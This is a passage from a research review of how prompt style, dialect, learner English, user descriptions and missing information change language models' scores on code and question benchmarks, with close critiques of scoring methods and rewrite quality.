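Documentation changes lower these models' scores by 22 points under the strict rule but only about 6 under the lenient one, although the programs are the same. Layout changes, such as an extra blank line, lower them by 9.5 points under the strict rule and not at all under the lenient one.

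Random variation probably explains much of the strict loss. Rabbi and colleagues used a small amount of random sampling, and some kinds of change produced the same text five times. The original prompt had to succeed only once, but the changed versions had to succeed all five times. Even if all five were identical, a model with a 90% chance of solving the task would pass every one only 59% of the time (0.9^5).

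*PromptResponse* (2026) also found that layout matters little. Average pass rates were 90.1% for prompts in JSON, 89.0% with simple formatting marks, 88.6% as plain text and 87.3% in YAML (like JSON, a structured data format). A version labelled "tuned" did much worse, at 74.8%. All ten attempts failed on 18.3% of the tuned prompts, compared with 3.7% of the plain-text ones. This could mean that the tuning removed something the tests required.

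Changing the function's name lowered the two newest models' results by about 15 points under the strict rule. In one of Rabbi and colleagues' examples, CodeGen-6B, a model from 2022, wrote a correct program for a function called "greatestCommonDivisor" but a faulty one when the name became "grewtestCommonDivisor". The documentation still explained the task correctly, so the model seems to have relied on the familiar name. A larger CodeGen model tested in *ReCode* was less affected, solving 30.5% of the original Python tasks and, under the strict rule, 27.4% when the names contained typing errors.

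Many of the documentation changes do not resemble ordinary writing. One kind inserts synonyms next to the original words, which turns "start with a given prefix" into "start get down with a given impart prefix". Two people rated how similar in meaning the original and altered prompts were in a sample of 300, and the average was about 0.95 out of 1. But their agreement on individual pairs was low, with Cohen's kappa between 0.06 and 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

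Rabbi and colleagues describe Java as the most robust of the three languages and C++ as the least, but in their strict results for documentation, Java had the largest relative loss in four of the six models and C++ in none. C++ did worse mainly when the existing code or the layout changed, which has little to do with how a user words a request.

*NLPerturbator* (2024) used variations meant to be more realistic, including repeated words, extra spaces and different phrasing, based on earlier research and a survey of professionals. Performance fell by an average of 4.8 to 6.1% across six code models, and by 21.2% in the worst case.

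### Changes in the structure of programs

Users may receive very different programs even when all of them work. *Code Roulette* (Paleyes, Sendyka and colleagues, 2026) measured this by comparing the structure of the programs that four models wrote before and after changes to the prompt. The models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B.

TSED compares two programs by representing each as a tree of commands and calculating how much editing would turn one tree into the other. The score is 1 for identical structures and 0 for completely different ones. It doesn't measure correctness, because two correct programs may have different structures, and a single wrong symbol can make a program incorrect without changing its structure much.

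The team replaced a growing share of the characters with ones from neighbouring keys, or a growing share of the words with synonyms. With typing errors, similarity fell quickly, to about 0.3 when 60% of the characters were wrong and the text was largely unreadable. With synonyms, similarity dropped at first and then declined slowly, ending just below 0.5 for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku and staying above 0.6 for Gemini. Paraphrases had a similar effect.

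The models sometimes wrote different programs from the same prompt, even with random sampling switched off, so these figures need a baseline. On the 22 open-ended tasks that the team wrote, programs from the same unaltered prompt had a similarity of only about 0.7. Changing 10% of the prompt reduced it to below 0.5. The changed wording therefore accounts for a fall of a little more than 0.2, and the rest of the difference from 1 was present without any change to the prompt. Similarity was higher on the two sets of programming exercises from the website LeetCode, especially the older set.

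In a small additional test, a language model expanded short requests such as "Write code to make a calculator" while playing a junior software engineer, a principal engineer, an astrophysicist and an English teacher who had never programmed. ChatGPT and Claude each received one prompt per persona and task. For the calculator, ChatGPT gave the junior engineer a few Python classes with tests and the principal engineer a web application. When the teacher asked for "the computer to write up a set of financial reports", ChatGPT gave instructions for sending in the data but no code.

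This test varied the content of requests as well as their style, because the personas could add any details they considered relevant. A principal engineer who asks for a system that runs in the cloud should get a different program from a teacher who wants a basic calculator. The test covered only three tasks and did not score the programs, so it gives examples of how requests may differ but does not estimate any loss of accuracy.

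### Telling a model who the user is

An experimenter can describe the user in the prompt without rewriting the request in that user's voice, as Akpinar and colleagues did with factual questions. This tests whether the model treats people differently when they make the same request. It differs from telling the model to play a role, such as an expert programmer.

In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) added a description of the user before each of 1,055 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems with hidden tests. They used sentences such as "You are assisting a developer with this background". The 18 descriptions combined three nationalities (Brazilian, Indian and Spanish), three genders and two levels of experience. The team had tried five ways of presenting this information and chose the one that most often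 led models to mention it, so weaker hints might have less effect.

Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 67.58% of the problems without a description and fewer with each of the 18 descriptions. The paper gives the average loss as 1.54 points, but the 18 losses it lists average 1.67. The only loss that was significant after correction for multiple comparisons was 3.6 points, with the description of an Indian, non-binary junior developer. With that description, the model failed 78 problems it had solved without one and solved 40 it had failed.

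All 18 results were lower, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because Gupta and colleagues compared every description with the same single run of the neutral prompt. If that run happened to score a point too high, all 18 losses would be a point too large. Comparing the descriptions with each other avoids this problem. Gemini solved an average of 65.4% of the problems with the descriptions of junior developers and 66.5% with those of senior developers.

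GPT-OSS-120B showed the opposite pattern. It solved 36.7% of the problems with the neutral prompt and an average of 41.2% with a description, and all 18 gains were statistically significant. Much of the gain seems to come from a drop in incomplete answers. There were 275 with the neutral prompt and 177 to 228 with each description, and the published percentages match a calculation that counts them as wrong. Among completed answers, about 50% were correct with the neutral prompt and 51% with a description, though this comparison is imperfect because the completed answers cover somewhat different problems.

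The descriptions had a clearer effect on presentation. Gemini included a culturally specific greeting such as "Olá" or "Namaste" in about 65% of its responses, although the problems were in English and had nothing to do with nationality. Its programs also scored lower, especially for junior developers, on an automatic index of how easy code is to maintain. GPT-OSS-120B showed no significant difference on that index.

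### Effect sizes compared

The studies use different measures, so the last column of the table gives the kind of change as well as its size.

| Study | Benchmark | Models | Change to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | HumanEval | 14 open models, 2023–2025 | Emotional and personal style, light to substantial | Pass rate changes by about 8 points, up or down |
| Rabbi and colleagues | HumanEval in three other languages | Two newest models, 2023–2024 | Documentation with errors, synonyms or paraphrases | Loss of 6 points (three of five) or 22 points (all five) |
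| *NLPerturbator* | HumanEval and MBPP, a set of basic Python tasks | Six code models, 2024 or earlier | Realistic errors and rewording | Average loss of 4.8–6.1% |
| Paleyes and colleagues | LeetCode and new open-ended tasks | Four models, 2024–2025 | Typing errors, synonyms and paraphrases, from light to extreme | Less similar programs; accuracy not measured |
| Gupta and colleagues | LiveCodeBench | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | User's background added, task unchanged | Average loss of 1.7 points |
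| Gupta and colleagues | LiveCodeBench | GPT-OSS-120B, 2025 | User's background added, task unchanged | Average gain of 4.5 points, affected by missing answers |

The lenient result from Rabbi and colleagues and the average from *NLPerturbator* are probably the closest to what a user would experience, because neither requires a model to succeed on every wording. The first is a loss of about 6 points, or 10% of the starting score, and the second is a loss of 4.8 to 6.1%. The 6-point loss is slightly larger than the average loss of 4 to 5 points on paraphrased multiple-choice questions. The DS-1000 persona experiment found a much larger gap, 28% of the starting score, but it compared the worst quarter of voices with the best. Gemini's smaller loss on LiveCodeBench is not evidence that newer models cope better with unusual wording, because the wording of the problems never changed.

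## Prompts written by students, dialect speakers and other users

In most of the experiments so far, a model rewrote the prompts. The low scores for less-educated voices therefore depend on how a model imitates such people, and the HumanEval results depend on how it imitates a tired or anxious programmer. Prompts that people write themselves avoid this problem because they contain the mistakes, shortcuts and odd phrases that people use, including some that no experimenter would think to ask a model for.

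People who write their own prompts rarely change only the style. Someone who describes a task in their own words also decides which facts to mention, and may leave one out without knowing that it matters. If the model then fails, either the wording or the missing fact could be the cause. Some researchers separate the two by asking people to reword a complete item without losing any details. Others start from prompts that people wrote freely, then change the wording or record which facts each prompt includes.

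### Beginners describe a program

*StudentEval* (2023) is a collection of 1,749 prompts for 48 programming problems, written by 80 students who had completed only one programming course. The students saw a function's name, its inputs and three to five examples of correct results, then wrote a description of the function. OpenAI's code-davinci-002 turned the description into a program, which the platform tested. If the program failed, the student could revise the description or give up. Models easily solved some of these problems when an expert wrote the description but often failed when a student did.

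Students and teachers often blame such failures on a lack of technical vocabulary. In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024) used the same prompts to test this against the simpler explanation that beginners leave out information the model needs.

In one of the problems, total_bill, the program must calculate the cost of a shopping list including sales tax. In one test, the list contains six eggs at 0.99, one milk at 1.49 and two loaves of bread at 3.50, the tax rate is 7%, and the correct result is 15.44. A student told the model to multiply the second and third item in each entry, add up the results and multiply the sum by the tax rate plus 1. That gives (6 × 0.99 + 1.49 + 2 × 3.50) × 1.07 = 15.4401, so the program failed. The student then added that if the result had more than two decimal places, the program should "shorten it to two decimal places", and the new program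 passed every test.

Both descriptions are in the same informal style, with no capital letters and long, loosely joined sentences. "Shorten" is also not the usual word for rounding. The second description succeeded because it contained one more fact.

### Replacing technical terms

To test the effect of vocabulary, the team took each student's first and last prompt for each problem, 953 in total. Two programming instructors marked every reference to any of 12 concepts, such as strings, lists and loops, whatever words the student had used. A program then replaced all references to one concept with a single alternative and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. For example, "Convert the input into integers" became "Convert the input into whole numbers". The 65 replacements included standard terms and terms that beginners use. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B each wrote 200 programs for every prompt, before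 and after the change.

Success rates fell significantly in 36 of the 130 comparisons and rose significantly in two, both with the larger model. The gains came from using "argument" for a function's input and "change" for converting data from one type to another. The losses are far too many to be due to chance, but chance alone would produce about three significant gains, so there is no good evidence that correcting students' terminology helps.

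The published estimates give each replacement's effect as a coefficient β, where the replacement multiplies the odds of success by e^β. A prompt with a 50% chance of success has odds of 1, so its chance after the replacement is e^β / (1 + e^β). For the smaller model, replacing the word for a list with "set" had a β of −2.4, which would lower a 50% chance of success to 8%.

| Concept | Replacement | New chance, Llama 3.1 8B | New chance, Llama 3.1 70B |
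|---|---|---|---|
| Integer | "whole number" | 39% (not significant) | 48% (not significant) |
| String | "word" | 35% | 48% (not significant) |
| String | "set of characters" | 20% | 25% |
| List | "set" | 8% | 9% |
| Return | "display" | 21% | 30% |
| Return | "print" | 5% | 6% |

Lucchetti and colleagues nevertheless describe the effects of wording as weak, because average success rates changed little. The average can change little even when wording has a larger effect on some prompts. Many of the prompts almost always failed, so their success rates could not fall much, and a prompt that almost always succeeds would still succeed most of the time. Success rates fall most for prompts between these extremes.

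The most harmful terms also change what the prompt means. In Python, a set, unlike a list, has no order or duplicates. Printing a result shows it on the screen but doesn't return it to the code that called the function, so the tests don't receive it. "Whole number", which keeps the meaning of "integer", had no significant effect on either model.

The standard terms "loop through" and "iterate through" also lowered the larger model's success rate, perhaps because a fixed phrase doesn't fit the grammar of every sentence.

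The experiment changed only single terms and short phrases and kept spelling, sentence structure and tone the same, so it can't show the effect of rewriting a whole prompt in an expert's style. The students came from three institutions, and both Llama models date from 2024.

### Counting the clues

To measure missing information, Lucchetti and colleagues divided each problem into clues, which are facts about what the function should do. The total_bill problem has eight, including the format of the shopping list and the need to round. Four experienced teachers marked the clues in 303 series of attempts at 33 problems. They also recorded whether each revision added a clue, deleted one, changed its level of detail or left the information unchanged.

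Students' final prompts succeeded 86% of the time when they contained every clue and 40% of the time when one or more clues were missing. Some incomplete prompts worked because the function's name revealed the missing fact or because the student had listed the answers to the tests.

Students often failed to notice what was missing from their prompts. Most solved the total_bill problem on their second attempt, after mentioning rounding. One student's first prompt contained most of the other clues. The student made a trivial change, then added detail about the shopping list, which the prompt already described well, and then supplied another missing clue, but never mentioned rounding and gave up. Across all problems, students whose revisions led back to an earlier wrong result succeeded in 30% of cases, compared with 72% for the others. Three quarters of the revisions in these loops only reworded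 clues or changed their level of detail.

The gap between 86% and 40% probably overstates the effect of adding a clue. A student who includes every clue may also understand the problem better and explain it more clearly. The teachers chose the clues partly by looking at what successful prompts had in common, so some of the link between clues and success comes from how the clues were chosen. The results also appear to come from code-davinci-002, the model the students used, and newer models might fill in more of the missing clues.

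Wording still matters in some cases. Complete prompts failed 14% of the time, though wording could explain only some of these failures, since others were plain errors by the model. In one problem, the program had to add up the masses of the planets in a table that also contained other objects. A student wrote "If the key is a planet", but the table was called "planets", so the program checked whether each object was in the table, which was always true.

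Of the revisions that led to a correct program, 11% changed only the wording, 28% added detail to an existing clue and 4% removed detail. The paper concludes that rephrasing without a new clue works less than half the time. But these are shares of successful revisions, so they don't show how often rephrasing works when a student tries it.

### Questions rewritten by speakers of African American English

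Beginners leave out facts because they don't know which ones the model needs, but writers who start from a complete question can keep all of them. Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, hired 13 speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) to rewrite 1,216 benchmark items in their dialect. The items cover programming, maths, logic and planning, and writers with a computer science background handled the 314 programming tasks. Other AAVE speakers checked that each version sounded natural, and people who don't speak the dialect checked that it kept the essential facts.

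The table compares success rates on the standard and dialect versions for six of the 13 models, without instructions to reason step by step.

| Model | Code, standard | Code, AAVE | All items, standard | All items, AAVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 81.8% | 82.5% | 89.2% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4o | 79.0% | 76.1% | 83.2% | 71.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.1% | 80.6% | 86.5% | 81.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.6% | 65.3% | 66.3% | 59.9% |
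| Phi-3-Medium | 54.5% | 43.3% | 51.3% | 45.4% |
| Phi-3-Small | 61.5% | 25.2% | 53.0% | 42.1% |
| Mean of all 13 | 63.2% | 56.3% | 59.7% | 52.9% |

The average loss was 6.8 points overall and 6.9 points on code. Without Phi-3-Small, which lost 36 points on code, the average loss on code would be about 4.5 points. The five commercial models lost an average of less than one point on code.

About 9 of the 11.6 points GPT-4o lost overall came from the 240 planning tasks, where its success rate fell from 78% to 31%. With instructions to reason step by step, its success rate on these tasks fell only from 76% to 66%. The dialect may therefore have affected whether the model worked through a plan before answering, not just how well it understood the question.

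Some of the programs may have failed the tests only because the function had the wrong name. In one prompt, the writer told GPT-4o "you gon' write a python function" and then gave the function's name, but it didn't treat that as an instruction to use the name.

The writers had to keep every fact, so most of the drop in accuracy should come from style, but probably not all of it. Lin and colleagues examined the errors and found unclear references to quantities in the maths problems. In another item, the writer changed "encode the answer" to "wrap it up", which is natural but less specific. Only one person wrote each version, so it is unclear whether a failure comes from the dialect or from that writer's choice of words.

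Lin and colleagues also compared the human AAVE rewrites with artificial changes to the standard questions. They added typing errors until the text was as hard for a model to predict as the AAVE version. Llama-3.1-70B and Phi-3-Medium still did better on the misspelled text than on the AAVE version. Inserting grammatical features of AAVE by rule also reduced performance less than the human rewriting did. The team concludes that rules miss the phrases and conversational habits of real speakers. Rules also leave more of the original text in place, so they are less likely to make a fact unclear.

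### Dialects and learner English produced by machine

Hiring writers is expensive, so larger studies of English varieties use machine rewriting instead. In *Trans-EnV*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) rewrote six benchmarks in 18 dialects, such as Irish and Australian English, and in the English of learners with ten first languages at two levels of skill. They took the features of each variety from linguists' descriptions of the dialects and from collections of learners' essays. Gemma-2-27B added the features one at a time, typically about two per item, and Llama-3.3-70B rejected edits that it judged to have changed the meaning.

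These are average accuracies for seven models on three of the benchmarks. In WinoGrande, the model chooses which of two options fits a gap in a sentence.

| Benchmark | Original | Dialects | Intermediate learners | Basic learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 75.2% | 73.7% | 68.4% | 67.4% |
| GSM8K | 94.7% | 92.7% | 78.5% | 75.4% |
| WinoGrande | 81.8% | 70.9% | 42.3% | 42.9% |

Dialect features lowered accuracy by only about 2 points on TruthfulQA and GSM8K, while basic learner English lowered it by 8 and 19 points. But much of the loss with learner English probably occurred because the edits damaged the questions. On GSM8K, all seven models scored between 72% and 77%, as would be expected if about a fifth of the problems had become unsolvable. On WinoGrande, they scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Harder wording alone shouldn't push accuracy below that level, so the edits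 may have changed which option was correct, or the models may have given answers that the scoring did not recognise.

The printed examples also suggest that the edits can obscure a question's meaning. After two edits, a maths problem about people who own cars begins "Joe has twice many car Robert". A reader can guess that Joe has twice as many cars as Robert, but the next sentence, in which Joe "sells 20% this one", is much harder to interpret. People who checked the edits found that about one in six of those accepted by the checking model had changed the meaning. If these errors were independent, two edits per item would change the meaning of about 30% of the items (1 − 0.836²), which is more than enough to explain the loss on GSM8K.

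Lee and colleagues found larger accuracy losses for learners whose first language is Arabic or Turkish than for French or Italian speakers. They suggest this is because models have seen less text related to Arabic and Turkish. The edits for those two languages may also have damaged more questions, so the comparison is weak evidence of how models perform for real Arabic or Turkish speakers.

Rojpaisarnkit, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *How Natural Language Proficiency Shapes GenAI Code for Software Engineering Tasks*, had models rewrite the HumanEval tasks in basic and in advanced English. All three models tested solved fewer tasks in basic English than in advanced English. Pass@1 fell from 79.3% to 76.2% for GPT-4o, from 93.9% to 91.5% for Claude Sonnet 4, and from 87.2% to 71.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The first two differences are only five and four tasks, so they could easily be due to chance.

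Gemini's difference is 26 tasks, but each model seems to have solved the descriptions it had rewritten itself, and Gemini simplified the most. By a measure based on the hardest word in each text, Gemini brought 24 descriptions below upper-intermediate level, while GPT-4o brought none. Rojpaisarnkit and colleagues do not report checking that the simpler versions kept every condition. In their printed example, the function "says 'True'" instead of returning it, which is similar to the confusion between printing and returning that did so much harm in the students' prompts.

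Learners also ask for help with tasks that have no single correct answer, such as writing an email. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) used real requests for writing help and had a model translate the Chinese ones into English at different levels of fluency. It then collected replies from 34 open models. The models mostly didn't copy spelling and grammar mistakes into their replies, but prompts with poor vocabulary and organisation led to replies with the same weaknesses.

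When one aspect of a prompt's fluency rose by one level on a four-level scale, a model judge rated the replies 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale. One of these aspects is how fully the writer develops the content, so a less fluent prompt may also contain less information. The ratings therefore don't isolate the effect of style, and they can't be converted into a loss of accuracy.

### Benchmark questions in users' own words

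People who use a model to answer a question can also add to their request, correct the model or ignore it. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) gave 396 MMLU questions to paid participants, who chatted with GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b before choosing an answer. Participants could not copy and paste the question, so they had to type it themselves. The study also gave the models the full questions and answer options directly, 50 times each, and let them reply freely.

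The table shows the results for participants who could use the model straight away.

| Subject | GPT-4o alone | Users with GPT-4o | Llama alone | Users with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 99% | 92% | 88% | 86% |
| High school maths | 85% | 70% | 64% | 62% |
| College maths | 73% | 52% | 41% | 46% |
| Conceptual physics | 97% | 84% | 62% | 67% |
| Moral scenarios | 72% | 79% | 49% | 72% |

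In maths and physics, users of GPT-4o scored 7 to 21 points lower than the model alone, while users of Llama scored about the same as the model alone or better. Users' scores are based on their final answers, so they also reflect what the users already knew. In the moral scenarios, people in the Llama group who answered without help got 79% right, more than either Llama alone or people using it.

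The experiment did not measure the effect of style separately, but the conversations partly show what went wrong. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 wrong answers to questions that GPT-4o always got right on its own. In 36% of these cases, the model had given the user the correct answer and the user chose another one, so neither style nor missing information can explain those errors. In the rest, the model gave a wrong answer or no clear answer.

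In 69% of the same cases, the user's opening question wasn't a near-exact rephrasing of the original. Users often asked a related but different question or left out something essential, which Chang and colleagues name as a main source of the difference. For example, one item is to choose which of 458, 463, 547 and 559 does not round to 500 when rounded to the nearest hundred. Without the four options, the question has countless correct answers, however well the user phrases it.

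Having to retype a question probably encouraged people to shorten it. Someone with a homework sheet on the screen would often paste it in full. But people who ask about their own problems have no prepared text to paste, and may leave out even more than those who retyped a question.

### Issue reports turned into user requests

Tests on software projects most clearly separate the effect of a prompt's style from the effect of the information it contains. In SWE-bench and its successors, a model must fix bugs or add features in real projects. The tasks come from issues, the reports that developers file on the code-sharing website GitHub. *Saving SWE-Bench*, by Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, rewrote such reports as requests like those developers type to a coding assistant. According to *RealSWE*, this changed several properties of each request at once, so the effect of style can't be separated from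 the effect of missing information.

*RealSWE* made the changes separately. It first compared the benchmark tasks with 718 opening requests that developers had typed to coding assistants. About 87% of the real requests were casual, while 94% of the benchmark tasks were formal. The real requests also gave less information. Only 5% of those asking for a bug fix described how the program should behave, compared with 74% of the benchmark's bug reports.

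Researchers rewrote 381 tasks to match real requests in style and content. The share of tasks solved fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points across seven models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. The drop was 9.1 points for bug fixes and 3.7 for new features.

To find the cause, the team tested four of the models on casually worded prompts that kept all the information, then removed one kind of information at a time. The table shows the average change in the share of tasks solved.

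| Step | Bug fixes | New features |
|---|---|---|
| Casual style, all information kept | 0.0 points | −1.8 points |
| Supporting details removed | −1.8 points | +0.7 points |
| Desired behaviour (bugs) or motivation (features) removed | −8.0 points | −3.4 points |
| Total | −9.8 points | −4.5 points |

For bug fixes, missing information accounted for the whole loss, and most of that loss came from prompts that didn't say what the program should do instead. Steps to reproduce the bug and details of the user's system made little difference on average. For new features, style accounted for 1.8 points of the 4.5-point loss (40%), but no style effect was statistically significant in any model.

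A small effect of style could still have gone unnoticed, because with 189 feature requests and a flip rate of 15%, the standard error for one model would be about 2.8 points. The casual style was also fairly mild. GPT-5.4 rewrote the reports as short, confident instructions but left code, error messages and file names intact, and it did not try to imitate typing errors, dialect or learners' English. The models could also read the project's code, which may have helped them understand casually worded requests.

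## How much of the effect comes from scoring, faulty rewriting or memorised wording

*RealSWE* found almost no loss from casual wording as long as a request kept all its information, while several studies of machine-written paraphrases found losses of about 5 points. Style may not have caused all of those losses. A scoring rule can reject correct answers in an unexpected form, and a rewrite can introduce errors into the question. A model may also have seen the original wording in training, which would raise its score only on that wording.

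### Marking rules that miss right answers

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that earlier research overstated how sensitive models are to prompts because it relied on rule-based scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each, and compared two scoring methods. On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the rule-based method treated the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. In the other method, a judge model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, received the question, the correct answer and the tested model's full reply, and decided whether the reply matched the correct answer.

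On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy as scored by the rule ranged from 25%, the level of guessing, to 90%, depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 28 percentage points with the rule and 0.5 with the judge. The judge also made the model rankings more stable. The table gives Spearman's rho between the rankings, averaged over all pairs of templates.

| Benchmark | Models ranked | Rule | Model judge |
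|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Four open | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenBookQA | Four open | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA (Diamond subset) | Four open | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | One open, three commercial | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | All seven | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The templates suggest why the rule failed so badly. One of them includes the instruction to reply "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows it will start with "I", so all four options probably have very low probabilities at that point, and comparing them, as the rule does, may reveal little about the model's answer. On NarrativeQA, the rule counts shared words, so "Fifty years" gets half marks if the accepted answer is "50 years".

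Rule-based scoring works well if it accepts different forms of the same answer. The MATH scorer simplifies algebraic expressions before comparing them, and its rankings were as stable as the judge's.

Using the judge also made the accuracy of two older models vary less. For Llama-2-7B, the standard deviation fell from 14 points to 2, and average accuracy rose from 37% to 56%. Scoring may therefore have contributed to the large template effects in early work, such as the 76-point gap that Sclar and colleagues found for LLaMA-2-13B.

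### How far the scoring explanation applies to style

These experiments varied the template but not the wording of the items. Many of the 12 templates change the option labels or the required answer format, which have little to do with a user's writing style. A study that rewrites the items keeps one template throughout, so a rule that scores replies to that template incorrectly will do so for both versions of a question. Part of the error cancels out when the tester subtracts one score from the other.

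Individual answers also continued to change between right and wrong when people did the marking instead of an automatic rule. For each benchmark, three students marked one model's replies to 50 questions under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. The share was 14% on ARC-Challenge and 48% on GPQA. Hua and colleagues conclude that templates have minimal impact on correctness, which holds for average accuracy but not for single answers. Gemma-2's average on ARC-Challenge hardly moved, for example, although the template affected whether it answered 7 of the 50 sampled questions correctly.

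Wording also affects accuracy in studies that don't score answers by matching text, such as the code generation experiments and BenchDrift, in which Thakur and colleagues used a model judge.

But a judge can add errors. When Gemini 2.0 Flash judged its own answers on ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of its accuracy across templates was 2 points, but half a point when GPT-4o mini judged them. Thakur and colleagues warn that a judge might accept a borderline answer more readily for one version of a question than for another, which would distort the balance between gains and losses.

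The table shows which results depend on which kind of marking.

| Marking method | Where it applies | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable option | Lunardi and colleagues; Arora and colleagues | The model was about to begin its reply in another way |
| Option found in the reply | Romanou and colleagues, multiple choice; Yin and colleagues | Refusals and unusual formats count as wrong |
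| Similarity to the accepted answer | Truong and colleagues, CoQA; Kostić and colleagues, SQuAD | Longer or differently worded answers lose marks |
| Running the program | Truong and colleagues, DS-1000; Ma and colleagues; Rabbi and colleagues; *RealSWE* | A misspelt function name fails the tests |
| Model judge | Thakur and colleagues | The judge may be more lenient towards one version |

The paraphrase study by Lunardi and colleagues is the largest that takes the most probable option as the model's answer, and this method seems to have missed many right answers. Llama-3.1-8B scored 66% on ARC-Challenge and Ministral-8B scored 58%, but both scored 83% in the experiment by Hua and colleagues, where a judge read full replies. GPT-4o mini's scores differed by only about 2 points between the studies. Some of the difference may arise because models that write a full reply can reason first, and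 the two studies may have used different sets of questions. The comparison casts doubt on the absolute scores, but the loss from paraphrasing may still be real, because Lunardi and colleagues scored the original questions and the paraphrases in the same way.

### The wording of the answer options

Some tests measure the probability a model assigns to each option's full text instead of its letter or number. The result then depends partly on how familiar the option's wording is to the model. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch to isolate this effect. They trained one on ordinary English web text and another on the same text after machine translation into Spanish and back. Apart from translation errors, the two training texts contained the same facts in different words.

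Their remedy, ParaEval, has a language model write five paraphrases of every option, right or wrong. The test then scores each option by its most probable version:

- Score of option i = the highest value of log P(version j of option i, given the question)

Suppose the correct option has a probability of 0.02 in the benchmark's wording and 0.06 in its best paraphrase, while a wrong option has 0.03 and 0.04 respectively. Standard scoring compares the benchmark's wordings and picks the wrong option, whereas ParaEval compares the best paraphrases and picks the correct one. In one of the printed examples, models scored "Streak test" higher than "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile".

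| Benchmark | Standard scoring: ordinary English | Standard scoring: back-translated | ParaEval: ordinary English | ParaEval: back-translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 72.3% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 70.3% |
| HellaSwag | 44.5% | 40.1% | 41.5% | 42.7% |

Under standard scoring, the model trained on ordinary English led by 2.3 points on ARC-Easy and 4.4 on HellaSwag. Under ParaEval, the ARC-Easy lead disappeared and the HellaSwag lead became a small deficit. The team found similar reductions when comparing English models with Spanish ones, including open models of 70 and 120 billion parameters.

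Janeiro and colleagues also paraphrased only some of the options. For the smallest English model, giving only the correct option its best paraphrase raised accuracy on ARC-Easy by about 8 points, and doing the same for only the wrong options lowered it by about 12. Much of this effect is automatic, because an option with six chances to score well will often beat options that have one. In the fairer comparison, where all options were treated alike, accuracy fell by 1.9 points, but 102 answers changed from wrong to right and 149 from right to wrong, together about a tenth of the questions.

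Most studies of writing style score a letter or number and leave the answer options unchanged, so this problem affects them little. The main exception is the MMLU experiment by Kostić and colleagues, where part of the accuracy lost with synonyms may be due to unfamiliar wording in the options.

### How well the studies checked their rewrites

Better scoring can't repair a question that has lost a fact. The studies differ greatly in how they looked for such losses.

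| Study | Check by models | Check by people |
|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues | Two models judged whether the accepted answers still followed, and agreed in about 85% of cases | Reviewed 60 extreme examples per benchmark |
| Thakur and colleagues | One model judged whether the answer was still the same | None |
| Lunardi and colleagues | None | None |
| Romanou and colleagues | GPT-5 rejected 0.2% of texts with word-level errors | Disagreed with GPT-5 on 6% of a sample |
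| Faghih and colleagues | Two models filtered the paraphrases | Rejected 2 to 8% of the pairs that remained |
| Lee and colleagues | One model filtered the edits | Found that about one in six accepted edits changed the meaning |
| Lin and colleagues | None, as people wrote the texts | Speakers checked the dialect, non-speakers the facts |

When people re-examined texts that a model had accepted, they found faults that the model had missed. Models can agree with each other and still be wrong, because they learn from similar data and may fill a gap in a text with the same plausible but wrong detail.

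When Thakur and colleagues used other models as the rewriter, checker and judge, the ranking of the tested models by fragility barely changed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.98. But changing only the checker and the judge lowered negative drift by about a fifth. They acknowledge that these swaps show agreement among models, not agreement with people, and call agreement with people the most important open question for trusting their exact figures. Their list of supposedly meaning-preserving rewrites includes "content removal" and "added ambiguity", which they applied to long problems.

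A short calculation shows how much damage a few faulty rewrites can do:

- Loss from faults = share of faulty rewrites × (accuracy on the originals − accuracy on the faulty versions)

A model might answer 90% of four-option questions correctly but have to guess on faulty ones, getting 25% right. Its accuracy would then fall by 1.3 points if 2% of rewrites were faulty, 3.9 points if 6% were, and 10.4 points if 16% were. A fault rate of 6% could therefore explain most of the 4 to 5 points that models lost on paraphrased multiple-choice questions. These are upper estimates, because a model can often still answer a slightly faulty question.

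### Rewrites that are answerable but harder

A rewrite can pass a check and still be harder than the original. In the persona study, the checking models only had to confirm the accepted answer, while the tested models had the more difficult task of finding it.

The passage about the neighbour's Chinese-speaking mother illustrates the difference. The question is which phrase the narrator learns first. In the original, the narrator can say only "hello" in Chinese and is now "working on some more Chinese words", of which "thank you" is "the first one". In the rewrite, the narrator is "trying to learn some Chinese words" and "started with" that phrase. "Thank you" still follows from the rewrite, so the item passes. But the rewrite omits "more", which helped to rule out "hello", and "first", which also appears in the question. The model's wrong answer, "ni hao" ("hello"), may owe more to these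 omissions than to the casual style.

To choose their checkers, Truong and colleagues altered 77 accepted answers, left the passages intact, and measured how well each model noticed the wrong answers. This doesn't test whether a model notices a faulty rewrite, which damages the passage but leaves the answer correct. A model might recognise the correct answer as plausible and overlook that the passage no longer supports it.

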